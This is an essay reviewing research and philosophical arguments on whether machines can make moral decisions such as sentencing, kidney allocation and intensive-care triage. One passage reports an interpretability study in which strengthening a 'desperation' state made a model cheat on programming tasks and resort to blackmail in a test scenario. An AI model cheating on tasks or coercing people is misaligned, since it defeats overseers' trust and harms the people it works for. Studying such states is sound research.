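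In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues report nine studies in which 6,282 participants received supportive replies written by AI, with only the label changed. Participants who believed a person had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than those who knew that AI had. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and it shrank when participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI to help.

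The two sets of results are compatible. AI's replies can be good enough to beat human ones even if the label makes people value them less. But the label can't have changed what the writer noticed, because the text was the same. People seem to want both the right words and someone who cares about them. That supports Montemayor and colleagues on a practical point, since a patient who knows that the sympathy comes from a machine may get less from it. It also shows that ordinary people, not only philosophers, care about acting for the right reasons. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that such encounters lack recognition between two people, which it considers more basic than empathy.

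Tests of emotional intelligence measure a narrower ability, usually by describing a situation and asking what the person in it probably feels or how best to handle the feeling. Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five such tests to six language models in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

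A system can therefore know a great deal about emotions without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling any, which counts against the claim that recognising emotions requires having them. However, these tests differ from sentencing because each question has an answer that the test's developers accept as correct. A high score also doesn't show concern for other people, since a psychopath could score well and still not care about them.

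### Choosing who gets a kidney

Choosing which of two patients should get a kidney is a better test of moral judgment, because people who know all the facts still disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same imaginary pairs of patients that earlier researchers had given to people. In one set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before they fell ill, and how many dependents they had. Like most people, the models usually favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable about dependents, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, preferred the patient with fewer.

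The differences grew when considerations conflicted. In a second set of choices, 289 people generally put age ahead of drinking, but might still choose a 70-year-old if the 30-year-old drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the patients' other characteristics.

The models' answers also rarely showed indecision. About 17% of people's answers in the first set went against the majority, while the share for individual models ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly, but the models hardly ever did. Offering other ways to avoid choosing, such as asking for more information, made little difference.

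This appears to fit Solove and Matsumi's prediction that machines would be rigidly consistent and insensitive to the difficulty of a hard choice, but the comparison with people is a little unfair to the models. The human answers vary partly because they come from many different people, and one person who answered the same questions 60 times, as each model did, would probably also repeat themselves. Dickerson and colleagues respond that a hospital would consult a single system repeatedly, so patients would face that system's rigidity and not the average of a crowd. This is a good reason to worry about using one model everywhere, but it doesn't show that any individual person judges more flexibly than the model.

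Interviews provide better evidence of that. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the American public to talk through similar choices. Four changed their minds during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of their judgments, sometimes because they wanted to know more about the patients. Yet many of them simplified the problem in ways a programmer would recognise. Some ignored all but a few features, and some gave each patient points for favourable features and compared the totals, much as Samuel's checkers program did with the squares on its board.

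The models' rigidity probably doesn't come from a lack of feeling, because training changed their answers. Dickerson and colleagues took 132 people who had each made 40 kidney decisions, trained smaller models on 30 of each person's decisions, and tested them on the other ten. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a chart of simple questions leading to an answer, reached 78%. Nobody thinks a decision tree has feelings, so whatever part emotion played in these people's choices, a program could reproduce most of them without it.

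The trained models could not reproduce people's doubts. They chose the coin flip more often, but usually on the wrong decisions, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which a person had chosen it. Perhaps knowing when a choice is hard requires feeling torn. It may also be that 30 decisions per person were too few to learn from, or that people's hesitation is partly random. The large models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the particular errors matter less than the fact that a model could be accurate without reproducing people's doubts.

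In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a small study from Singapore by Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), 15 people aged 40 and over taught a program their wishes about resuscitation, then compared its choices with their own in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. The choices matched 86.7% of the time. Relatives and other human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research the study cites. The program had an advantage, because participants had just told it what they wanted, while relatives often have to guess years later and under great strain. Still, a relative's love for a patient evidently doesn't guarantee knowing what the patient would choose.

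The kidney and resuscitation results suggest that the models missed some things that people notice, especially how difficult a choice is, but they give little reason to blame this on a lack of feeling.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to weapons that choose their own targets, one that would hold however well the weapons performed. Most of their argument would apply equally well to a machine acting as a judge.

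One argument against automating moral decisions is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules can't exercise it. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, objects that programmers need not write the rules, because a machine can learn from examples. Language models have since made this objection much stronger. The post also describes a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with none that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to justify the additional deaths the soldier would cause on the grounds that the soldier has better judgment.

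Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore need their other argument, which applies even to a machine that always chooses as a good soldier would:

1. Anyone who decides whether to kill should act for the right reasons, and a killing that is otherwise permissible is morally worse if they don't.
2. To act for a reason, one must have certain attitudes, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, or the attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the act.
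3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So a machine cannot act for the right reasons.
5. So there is always a serious moral reason against letting a machine decide whether to kill.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the opening premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins the army to kill people of a race he hates, but obeys all the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who obeys the same laws and is completely unmoved by killing. Most people would be troubled by an army that knowingly recruited either of them. Purves and his colleagues add that just war theory, going back to Augustine, requires a right intention as well as a just cause.

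Even when the act is the same, the motive matters partly because it affects what people do next. The racist's hatred happens to lead him to fire the same shots that duty requires, as inclination and duty happened to coincide in Kant's kind man, but if circumstances changed he might commit a massacre. A defendant whose judge hates him has the same complaint even if the sentence is correct, because the judge would have sentenced him harshly whatever he had done. But this worry is about reliability, so it would apply to a machine only if the machine might also behave differently when circumstances changed. People could investigate that by testing it in many circumstances.

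Suppose the racist soldier would never break the rules. Many people would still think that something was wrong with what he did, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on that reaction. A critic can say that it is really a judgment of his character, because the enemy soldier he shoots suffers exactly what he would have suffered if anyone else had shot him. Philosophers disagree about whether a bad motive can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, so the premise that it can is reasonable but far from certain.

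A machine isn't much like the racist, because it doesn't hate anyone. Young (2022) builds a reply on this difference in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some act from revenge or contempt. Young thinks it is better to deploy something that cannot act for a wrong reason than people who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. Soldiers' reasons would make them preferable to machines only if the soldiers were ideal, and even then machines might be the better choice if they saved more lives.

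Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that the sociopath also acts for no wrong reason, yet still troubles us. Young's reply works only if acting for no moral reason is less bad than acting for a wicked one. That seems right for a single act, since most prisoners would rather face an indifferent judge than one who enjoyed punishing them. It is less obvious over thousands of cases, because the machine would lack the right reasons every time and human judges only some of the time.

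The argument also has an awkward consequence, which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept. A landmine that could spare civilians would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would face an objection that does not apply to an ordinary landmine, which kills whoever steps on it. They say that the lives saved could outweigh this objection, both for such a landmine and for autonomous weapons in general, which they do not want to prohibit absolutely. Their argument therefore gives a reason against these weapons that no improvement in machines would remove, but it does not establish a principled limit, because a large enough improvement could outweigh that reason.

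The premise that machines have no attitudes also needs support. A chess program behaves as if it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. If wanting and believing are just states that play a certain part in producing behaviour, machines may already have simple versions of them. If those states must also be conscious, the premise depends on machines not being conscious, and the right-reasons argument becomes an argument about whether machines feel anything.

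### Moral zombies

*Can Machines Become Moral?* (Big Questions Online, 2016) complains that many people ask whether machines could become moral only to answer no, usually without looking at any evidence. Véliz also answers no in *Moral zombies* (2021), but explains why feeling should matter. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experiences. Véliz calls algorithms a kind of functional moral zombie because they perform some of the tasks of moral agents but feel nothing.

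Véliz argues, like the Oxford essay on computers and moral responsibility, that someone who has never felt pain can't fully understand what it means to inflict it. For an algorithm, a "value" can only be an item on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight. A program could take a defendant's suffering into account by giving it a weight of 0.3, but the suffering would not matter to it. Véliz concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that without valuing anything they cannot act for moral reasons. She therefore thinks algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable.

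Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still understand that torture is wrong. But they do know fear, grief and disappointment, so Véliz could say that they have suffered enough in other ways to understand. She would then need to explain how close a person's own experience has to be to the suffering they are judging. Most judges have never been to prison, and hardly anyone thinks that this alone disqualifies them from sending others there.

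Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but says she can't prove it of rocks either. The comparison was more convincing in 2021, when she could point out that algorithms resembled people in only a few tasks. Programs that hold long conversations about grief resemble people in many more. This isn't evidence of feeling by itself, but it makes the question harder to dismiss. If a machine turned out to feel, her objection to it would disappear.

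Even if Véliz is right that algorithms are not moral agents, that doesn't show that they would sentence people badly, or that they shouldn't do it at all. Doctors rely on thermometers, which have no understanding of illness. To rule out machine sentencing, her supporters also have to argue that only a moral agent should sentence people, most plausibly because someone must be able to answer for the sentence. This claim is about responsibility, so no experiment on compassion or emotional intelligence could support or refute it.

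In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow draws on Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same position. He also thinks that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Advice to forgive, for example, means more from a woman whose son was murdered than from a stranger who has never had anything to forgive. A machine has no life that could give its words this force, so Sparrow believes it can offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

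This argument is convincing for advice but less so for courts. A legal system tries to make the sentence depend as little as possible on which judge hears the case, and a defendant would have good grounds for appeal if a judge treated the sentence as a personal dilemma. But judges also tell defendants that they have done something terrible, and it probably matters to both the defendant and the victim that the speaker is a person who could have been hurt in the same way.

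### States that work like emotions

All three arguments assume that machines have nothing like emotions. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested part of that assumption in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the patterns of activity inside the model that went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared in situations where a person might feel the emotion. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the fear pattern was stronger the more dangerous the dose was.

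The researchers then strengthened or weakened these patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, and to resort to blackmail in an invented scenario. Strengthening the pattern for calm made both less likely. The researchers call these states "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do, but say the findings don't show that the model feels anything.

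The findings barely affect Véliz's argument, because she would expect a moral zombie to have states that nobody feels. They count more strongly against the claim that machines lack the attitudes needed to act for reasons, at least for anyone who defines attitudes by what they do. They also make it more plausible that something other than feeling can direct a machine's attention to what matters, since the fear pattern responded to the size of the dose and not just to alarming words.

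But if these states can do some of the good that emotions do, they can also do some of the harm. A model that behaves worse when its desperation pattern is strong has a weakness similar to that of the Louisiana judges after a football defeat, and a defendant could not notice it. Researchers with access to the model's internals could at least measure the state and turn it down before the next case, which nobody can do with a judge's emotions.

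## Respect for the person judged and responsibility for the decision

Suppose researchers could remove every internal state that distorts a machine's sentencing, and a panel of experienced judges agreed with every sentence it passed. A defendant might still feel wronged by the people who left the decision to a machine, rather than by the sentence. Several philosophers and lawyers think this complaint is justified. Their arguments concern what people owe one another, so they would apply no matter how accurate the machine became.

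### From respect to a human decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) limits her argument to decisions that can change a person's life and that fall to someone who already has duties towards that person, as a judge has towards a defendant or a doctor towards a patient. Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment.

She starts from a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem that people earn by their character or achievements. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person. A judge may have no esteem for a burglar but still owes him recognition respect. Susienka's argument then runs roughly as follows:

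1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect simply as a human moral agent.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, a correct outcome is not enough to show this respect. Somebody has to see the person as a vulnerable equal and accept the decision as their own, knowing what it will do to that person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. Only a moral agent can bear that weight. A machine cannot, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
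4. So if a judge or doctor leaves the decision to a machine, nobody bears its weight, and the person doesn't receive the respect they are owed.
5. So people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

The third step depends on what machines are like, which is the subject of the dispute over moral zombies. Susienka adds that even if a machine could bear responsibility for the decision, people might still be wrong to hand it over, because the machine would not have the obligations that people have to one another.

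The second step doesn't follow from Darwall's definition. A legislature can give full weight to the fact that defendants are persons when it decides how courts will sentence them. It might choose a machine for that reason, believing that nobody should spend an extra month in custody because a football team lost. Susienka considers a similar objection, that a machine would treat everyone equally, and answers that equal treatment is still not recognition by a judge. Her argument therefore requires respect to come from a particular person in each case.

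That requirement seems right for some relationships but wrong for others. If a doctor has treated a patient for years and lets an automated message announce that treatment will stop, the doctor has failed the patient even if stopping is the correct decision. But students don't usually feel insulted by anonymous marking, which is meant to keep the examiner from knowing who they are. Susienka has to explain why a defendant is more like the patient than the student. Her most promising answer is that a judge who takes away a defendant's liberty ought to face the defendant.

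A judge can bear the weight of a decision without working out the answer alone. They could read a machine's recommendation, study the file and adopt the recommended sentence as their own. Susienka objects to a judge who only reports what the machine produced. In principle, even a judge who always followed the score could satisfy her, but she doubts that many would. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that people who supervise automated systems may hesitate to intervene and end up as "moral crumple zones". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, they take the blame for a system they only partly control. The defendant could blame such a judge for the sentence, even though the judge had not considered the case.

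### What outsourcing does to the people who decide

Susienka's second claim is that people who hand over these decisions also damage their own dignity. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1937 that democracies start to break down when citizens no longer feel "effective responsibility" for their society. She expects that if machines infer what people want from their data and act for them, people will stop thinking of themselves as responsible for the results.

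In court, this responsibility includes asking whether the law itself is right. A judge who has to send a frightened 19-year-old to prison for ten years has reason to ask whether the penalty is too harsh. Jurors who think a law is unjust sometimes go further and acquit a defendant they believe is guilty. A machine could match every sentence that human judges would pass under existing law without anyone having to ask whether that law is right.

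This is partly a prediction about how people will behave, which Susienka supports more with argument than with evidence, and it could be wrong. A legislature that received a yearly summary of every machine-made sentence might notice an unjust penalty sooner than judges who each saw a few cases. But a summary would not make anyone look at the 19-year-old, and some people recognise an injustice only when they have to carry it out.

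The two claims support different legal rights. If machine sentencing wrongs only the defendant, the defendant can choose to accept it. Susienka would allow this, for example, for someone from a group that human judges have long treated unfairly. Many governments have endorsed this kind of opt-out. But if machine sentencing also harms citizens' sense of responsibility, no single defendant can give up the protection on everyone else's behalf, which is a reason to exclude machines altogether. Susienka wants the public to set the boundaries rather than exclude machines altogether, and she accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option despite the moral loss.

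### Answering for the reasons

In his lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) bases his argument on the meaning of punishment. Courts punish adults but not small children or animals, because punishment treats someone as able to act on reasons and answer for their conduct. Tasioulas suggests that the fullest form of this respect also requires a sentencer who can take responsibility for the sentence. A human judge can commit to upholding the law and answer for applying it in a particular case. The people who designed and installed a machine also have some responsibility, but he considers it too remote and too widely shared to replace the judge's.

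Answering for a decision involves more than getting it right. Lex Machina, a program that Tasioulas discusses, predicts the winners of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do. It uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. A judge who decided a case on that basis could not defend the ruling to the losing side, even if it was legally correct.

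A better machine might reason from the law, as Moor imagined, and its explanation might satisfy the losing side's lawyers. Tasioulas would still distinguish between producing a justification and being answerable for it. A judge who gives bad reasons can admit the mistake, feel ashamed of it or resign. This answerability has little to do with lawsuits, since immunity protects judges from most of them, as it did the judge in Nevada.

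Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even when they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm.

If defendants mainly need someone who can answer for the sentence, they may not need a human judge from the start. A machine could pass sentence, and any defendant who objected could have a judge rehear the case and take responsibility for the result. Tasioulas accepts that an appeal may sometimes be enough, while other decisions may call for an opt-out or a complete ban. He also suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, though societies may differ on which ones. Such a right would protect against a thoroughly automated world, but it would not settle whether a person must decide a particular defendant's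 case.

### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that a judge should be someone who could one day be in the defendant's position. Their main example is the criminal jury. Any juror might later stand trial under the same laws, which encourages the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" and makes the verdict part of how a community governs itself. A machine can't go to prison, so it can't trade places with the person it judges, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants.

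*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) presents role-reversibility as a principled limit on automation, a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better in every utilitarian respect. It also says that role-reversal makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Tasioulas defines mercy as treating people more leniently than they deserve out of concern for their welfare, perhaps because they have repented or suffered an abusive childhood. A program could reduce the same sentences by the same amounts as a merciful judge, but he thinks the reductions would mean something different, because the program could not respond to the offender as a fellow human being who might have lived the same life. A prisoner who goes home two years early may care much less about that difference than about the two years.

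Huq argues that mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. This doesn't quite follow, because a defendant might have a right to a judge capable of mercy without having a right to mercy itself. Similarly, a convicted person can be entitled to have an appeal heard by a court with the power to allow it, without being entitled to win.

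Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a more serious objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For instance, being subject to the criminal law helps to keep human judges from ceasing to care how harsh it is, or from punishing outsiders more severely than their friends. A machine has no friends to protect, so it may not need the same restraint, just as a self-driving car need not fear death to drive carefully. The objection is weaker against the idea of self-government, because citizens may value judging one another for its own sake, and a machine would take that role from them even if it supplied all the other benefits.

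But existing courts only partly meet this standard. An adult judge will never again be a juvenile defendant, and a citizen who orders a foreigner's deportation can't be deported. Few people think this alone makes the rulings illegitimate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the judge need only be vulnerable in a similar way, as someone who has been young or could lose a home. That would make the requirement more realistic, but also bring it close to Susienka's idea of shared vulnerability.

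### Hurried officials and impersonal systems

Huq questions the assumption that a human decision is more dignified than a machine's. In busy courts and welfare offices, a person may wait for hours to see an official who judges them in a few minutes. The official is a powerful stranger who may discuss their failings in public and may dislike them for bad reasons or for none. A machine would not judge them in this way, so Huq thinks people may often keep more of their dignity if no human examines them.

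He also doubts that a human decision is always easier to understand. A defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. The wish to deal with a person may depend on what people are used to, in which case their children will find machine decisions ordinary.

Huq is right that a human decision-maker does not guarantee respect. Someone applying for housing may well prefer a form on a screen to an official who sneers at them. But Susienka could agree, because the official who sneers also fails to give the applicant recognition respect. Huq's reply defeats the claim that people have a right to a decision by just any human, but there could still be a right to a decision by someone who attends to the case.

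A case that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil shows the difference. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. A human official who merely read out the result would not have helped her. The case shows what Susienka means by attention, but it doesn't prove that people must decide, because a more accurate system might not have made the mistake.

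The narrower right costs much more to provide, because giving every applicant half an hour of real attention takes many more officials than putting a person at the end of an automated process. If a government can't afford them, the applicant's choice is between a hurried official and a machine, and Susienka's argument gives little reason to prefer the official. Tasioulas responds that people can reasonably hope for answerability and solidarity from human judges, even when they don't get them, but cannot hope for either from a machine. That is a good reason to try to improve the courts, but it is less help to someone whose case will be heard before they improve.

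Being subject to a machine's decision might also be degrading in itself. Yuval Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, points out that deciding someone's fate usually implies a higher position in a hierarchy. When a machine decides, some people may feel that society has ranked machines above them. Yet drivers who stop at an automatic traffic light don't think it outranks them, because they see it as a tool of the city that installed it. A sentencing machine would similarly carry out the will of the state. Whether defendants would see it that way is uncertain, and Shany accepts that many people might prefer a machine.

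### When nobody is to blame

An official who treats an applicant badly can apologise or lose their job. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when machines learn, there may be nobody to hold responsible in this way. John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). When an ordinary machine causes harm, people trace the fault to its designer or owner, who controlled how it worked. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that no designer chose and no owner could have predicted. The machine can't be responsible and it would be unfair to blame the people, so there is a responsibility gap. Matthias concluded that society must either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or stop using these machines.

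Suppose a hospital's program has learned from old records to rank patients by urgency. One night it gives a patient low priority because of an odd pattern in the data, and the patient dies. The programmers did not write a rule that produced this ranking, the hospital had tested the program carefully, and the doctor on duty had no reason to doubt it.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Cindy Friedman divides the replies to Matthias into those that deny the gap exists, those that accept it without much concern and those that treat it as a serious problem. One way to deny the gap is to say that the hospital is responsible because it used the program knowing it might behave unpredictably, much as a person is responsible for a trained animal. Another is to say that if nobody deserves blame, nothing is missing. After all, families also have no one to blame when a patient dies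 from an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen.

The second reply is too quick. Before the hospital bought the program, a doctor would have ranked the patients, and the family could have asked whether the doctor had been careful. Now there may be no equivalent person to ask. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the disagreement to an older question about how much reactive attitudes matter. These are feelings about people's conduct, such as resentment and guilt. Better testing and an insurance fund can close most of the gap for someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about preventing harm and paying compensation, but not for someone who thinks resentment needs a suitable target.

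The gap in blame matters only when something goes wrong, so it becomes less important as machines make fewer mistakes. This weakens it as an argument for a principled limit. Susienka's argument avoids this weakness. She says explicitly that she is describing a different gap, which remains when the decision is correct.

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik asks when handing control to a computer is a rational transfer of authority and when an irresponsible abdication. He thinks people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether a person's or a computer's, but that they keep what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be ready to check, at least from time to time, that the computer is doing what they authorised it to do, and to take its authority away if necessary.

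On this view, the hospital has transferred authority if it regularly audits the program's rankings and could stop using it, but it has abdicated if nobody checks the rankings or nobody on the staff could still rank the patients without the program. The loss of that skill is easy to overlook because a hospital may keep the legal power to switch the program off long after it has become unable to do without it. Kuflik warns that people who lose touch with the experience on which a program was based become more fallible. Susienka similarly fears that automation will discourage institutions from training people to decide.

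Kuflik's standard allows a machine to make individual decisions, provided people supervise the whole arrangement. But he also thinks it can matter who does something as well as how it turns out. A computer might choose a better present for a friend than you would, but choosing it yourself is part of giving it. If sentencing is like this, oversight will not be enough, because having a person decide would be part of what makes a sentence proper.

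### Guilt and agent-regret

Part of what a person contributes may be how they feel about the decision afterwards. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a feeling he called agent-regret, which differs from guilt because it doesn't require believing that one has done wrong. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will be sorry that it happened, but the driver will feel something more because he did it. He may want to make amends even though he owes nothing. People will try to comfort him, but they would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander.

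Williams also thought that a person can make the right choice and still have something to regret. Danaher explains this by comparing conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. Someone who believes they married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday drops the first belief entirely. But someone who wants to spend the same summer in Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, may go on wishing they had seen New York. Williams thought that conflicts between obligations are like conflicts between desires. The obligation a person could not meet leaves what philosophers call a moral remainder.

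A machine that feels nothing can have neither guilt nor agent-regret, even if it prints an apology. The bereaved parents may lose something as a result, because a driver who visits them shows that their child's death matters to the person who caused it. But if driverless lorries killed exactly as many children as lorries with drivers do, fewer drivers would have their lives ruined by accidents they could not prevent. That seems clearly an improvement, so long as somebody still visited the parents.

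### One intensive-care bed

Danaher thinks that sparing people this kind of burden can be a good reason to use a machine. One of his examples is a doctor who can save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old, but not both. Suppose both need the last intensive-care bed and will almost certainly die without it. With the bed, the older patient has a 70% chance of surviving and would then live for about eight more years. The younger has a 50% chance and would then live for about 30. The hospital should choose the older patient if it wants the best chance of saving a life, but the younger if it counts expected years of life, because half of 30 is 15 while 70% of eight is 5.6.

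Suppose a machine gives the bed to the younger patient, experienced doctors agree with the choice, and the older patient dies. Nobody has made a mistake, so nobody is to blame. But the hospital had a duty to the older patient too, and that duty isn't cancelled because the younger one was expected to live longer. Danaher calls such a choice tragic, because the obligations conflict and any decision leaves a moral remainder.

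He describes three ways the doctor could cope. She could persuade herself that the arithmetic settled everything, which would protect her from distress but be a kind of self-deception. She could accept responsibility and live with it, which is honest but may expose her to lasting guilt and unfair blame. Or she could pass the decision to somebody else. People often do this, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field, but it may only move the burden. Social media companies, for example, spare the rest of us violent images by paying moderators to look at them, and the moderators suffer for it.

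A machine doesn't suffer when it makes a tragic choice, so Danaher thinks handing the choice to one can reduce the burden on people. This works only if people also accept that the doctor is no longer responsible for the choice. If they still look for someone to blame, she will carry the burden anyway. Danaher therefore welcomes the responsibility gap that most writers want to close, but only for tragic choices and reliable machines. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

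The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that the burden can disappear in this way. In his view, the hospital is as responsible for the allocation as if it had made the choice itself, because it chose to use the machine. Danaher replies that the farmers can be right to appoint an arbitrator without being responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegate it.

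But the hospital, unlike the farmers, has to decide whether the machine will count years of life or chances of survival, and in this case that choice determines who gets the bed. If the two patients' claims were equal, the hospital could draw lots and would need no machine. Danaher answers that many choices involve so many unequal considerations that people will want a system to weigh them. That is true, but the better the reasons for choosing one patient, the more reasonable it is for the other patient's family to ask somebody to defend those reasons.

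Danaher recognises that spelling out such priorities could make the burden heavier, and suggests that hospitals might sometimes prefer a system whose weighing nobody can see. This is the least convincing part of his argument. If the dead woman's daughter asked why her mother had not received the bed, the hospital would be unable to tell her because it had chosen such a system. A hospital that had closed beds to save money could also use the system to hide its own part in the shortage. Danaher responds to that danger by proposing that hospitals discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is really tragic, but that discussion would not tell the daughter why her mother was passed over.

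A hospital could keep much of the relief Danaher wants without this secrecy. Its staff and the public could agree on the priorities in advance, and a machine could apply them. The people who set the priorities might need the bed one day, so the rule would be role-reversible even though the machine is not. A doctor could then explain the decision to the daughter and tell her how sorry the hospital was. She could talk to someone who understood her loss, and the doctor would not have had to choose between two patients.

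This might not satisfy Susienka, who wants a person to endorse the decision for this particular patient. A doctor who did so would take back some of the burden of deciding. Susienka and Danaher agree that a machine could leave nobody with that burden, but she thinks this wrongs the patient and he thinks it can be a mercy to the doctor. Danaher gives no evidence that doctors would feel less distress if a machine chose. They might feel more if they had to turn away a patient they would have admitted.

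Danaher's argument is more persuasive for allocating the hospital bed than for most criminal sentences. The hospital isn't criticising the older patient when it gives the bed to someone else, so Tasioulas's point about punishment doesn't apply to her. A sentence can be tragic too, as when prison would separate a guilty mother from her young children, and the judge might be glad to let a machine decide. But the court is also condemning what the mother did, which gives her a reason the patient doesn't have to want a human judge.

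## The argument from accuracy against reserving decisions for humans

A mother awaiting sentence may have good reason to want a human judge, but she also has reason to want her case decided correctly. If machines made fewer mistakes than people, reserving the decision for humans would leave some defendants in jail whom a machine would have released, and anyone defending that rule would have to explain to them why it was justified.

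Suppose, using invented numbers, that courts decide 10,000 times whether to hold a defendant in jail until trial. If judges get 12% of these decisions wrong and a machine would get 8% wrong, the judges make 1,200 mistakes and the machine would make 800. Banning the machine would therefore lead to 400 more mistakes.

The judges and the machine would not be wrong about exactly the same people, though. Perhaps both would be wrong about 300 defendants, only the judges about 900 and only the machine about 500. The ban would then cause 900 mistakes and prevent 500 others. Switching to the machine would reduce mistakes overall, but it would get 500 cases wrong that judges would have got right.

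The argument for the machine is strongest before anyone knows whose case will go wrong. If mistakes are equally likely in every case, every defendant faces a 12% risk of a wrong decision from a judge and an 8% risk from the machine. Each has the same reason to choose the machine, and a ban leaves them all with the higher risk.

Courts already accept extra mistakes for the sake of a principle. Because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, they acquit many guilty people, and they would probably make fewer mistakes overall if they convicted everyone who was more likely guilty than not. A supporter of a principled limit could accept the 400 mistakes for the same reason. But the standard of proof protects defendants from wrongful conviction, the mistake they have most reason to fear, while the ban exposes them to more mistakes. Supporters of the ban have to say what defendants get in return,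 and their answer may justify 400 wrong parking fines but not 400 wrongful detentions.

### Four possible justifications

Huq considered four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the affected person's chance to take part and give reasons, the way the state treats individuals, and the effects on everyone else. He concluded that none of them supports a general right.

He points out that the law entitles people to a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, not to a correct result. He thinks machines will usually meet that standard better than humans at tasks both can do. One study he cites, of people charged with domestic violence, estimated that machine forecasts could cut repeat offending among those released from 20% to 10%.

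People may also want a human to hear their side. Huq doubts that the law gives much weight to taking part for its own sake, since most defendants speak through a lawyer. A better argument is that the person may know something the machine doesn't, as Catherine Taylor did when the background check wrongly flagged her. Huq answers that a human reviewer will make new mistakes as well as correct old ones. People whom the machine rightly refused will appeal too, and the reviewer can't always tell them from those it wrongly refused. He also expects people with more money and education to appeal more often. In several studies he cites, probation officers who overrode a statistical prediction made it less accurate. He would rather correct the system's data, because he thinks people are due a better machine decision, not a consistently unreliable human one.

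This is a good objection to reviewers who weigh the whole case again. It is less convincing against a reviewer who only checks whether the records are correct, which was all that Taylor needed. Someone who has lost a home because of a wrong record gains little from a promise that the next version of the system will have better data.

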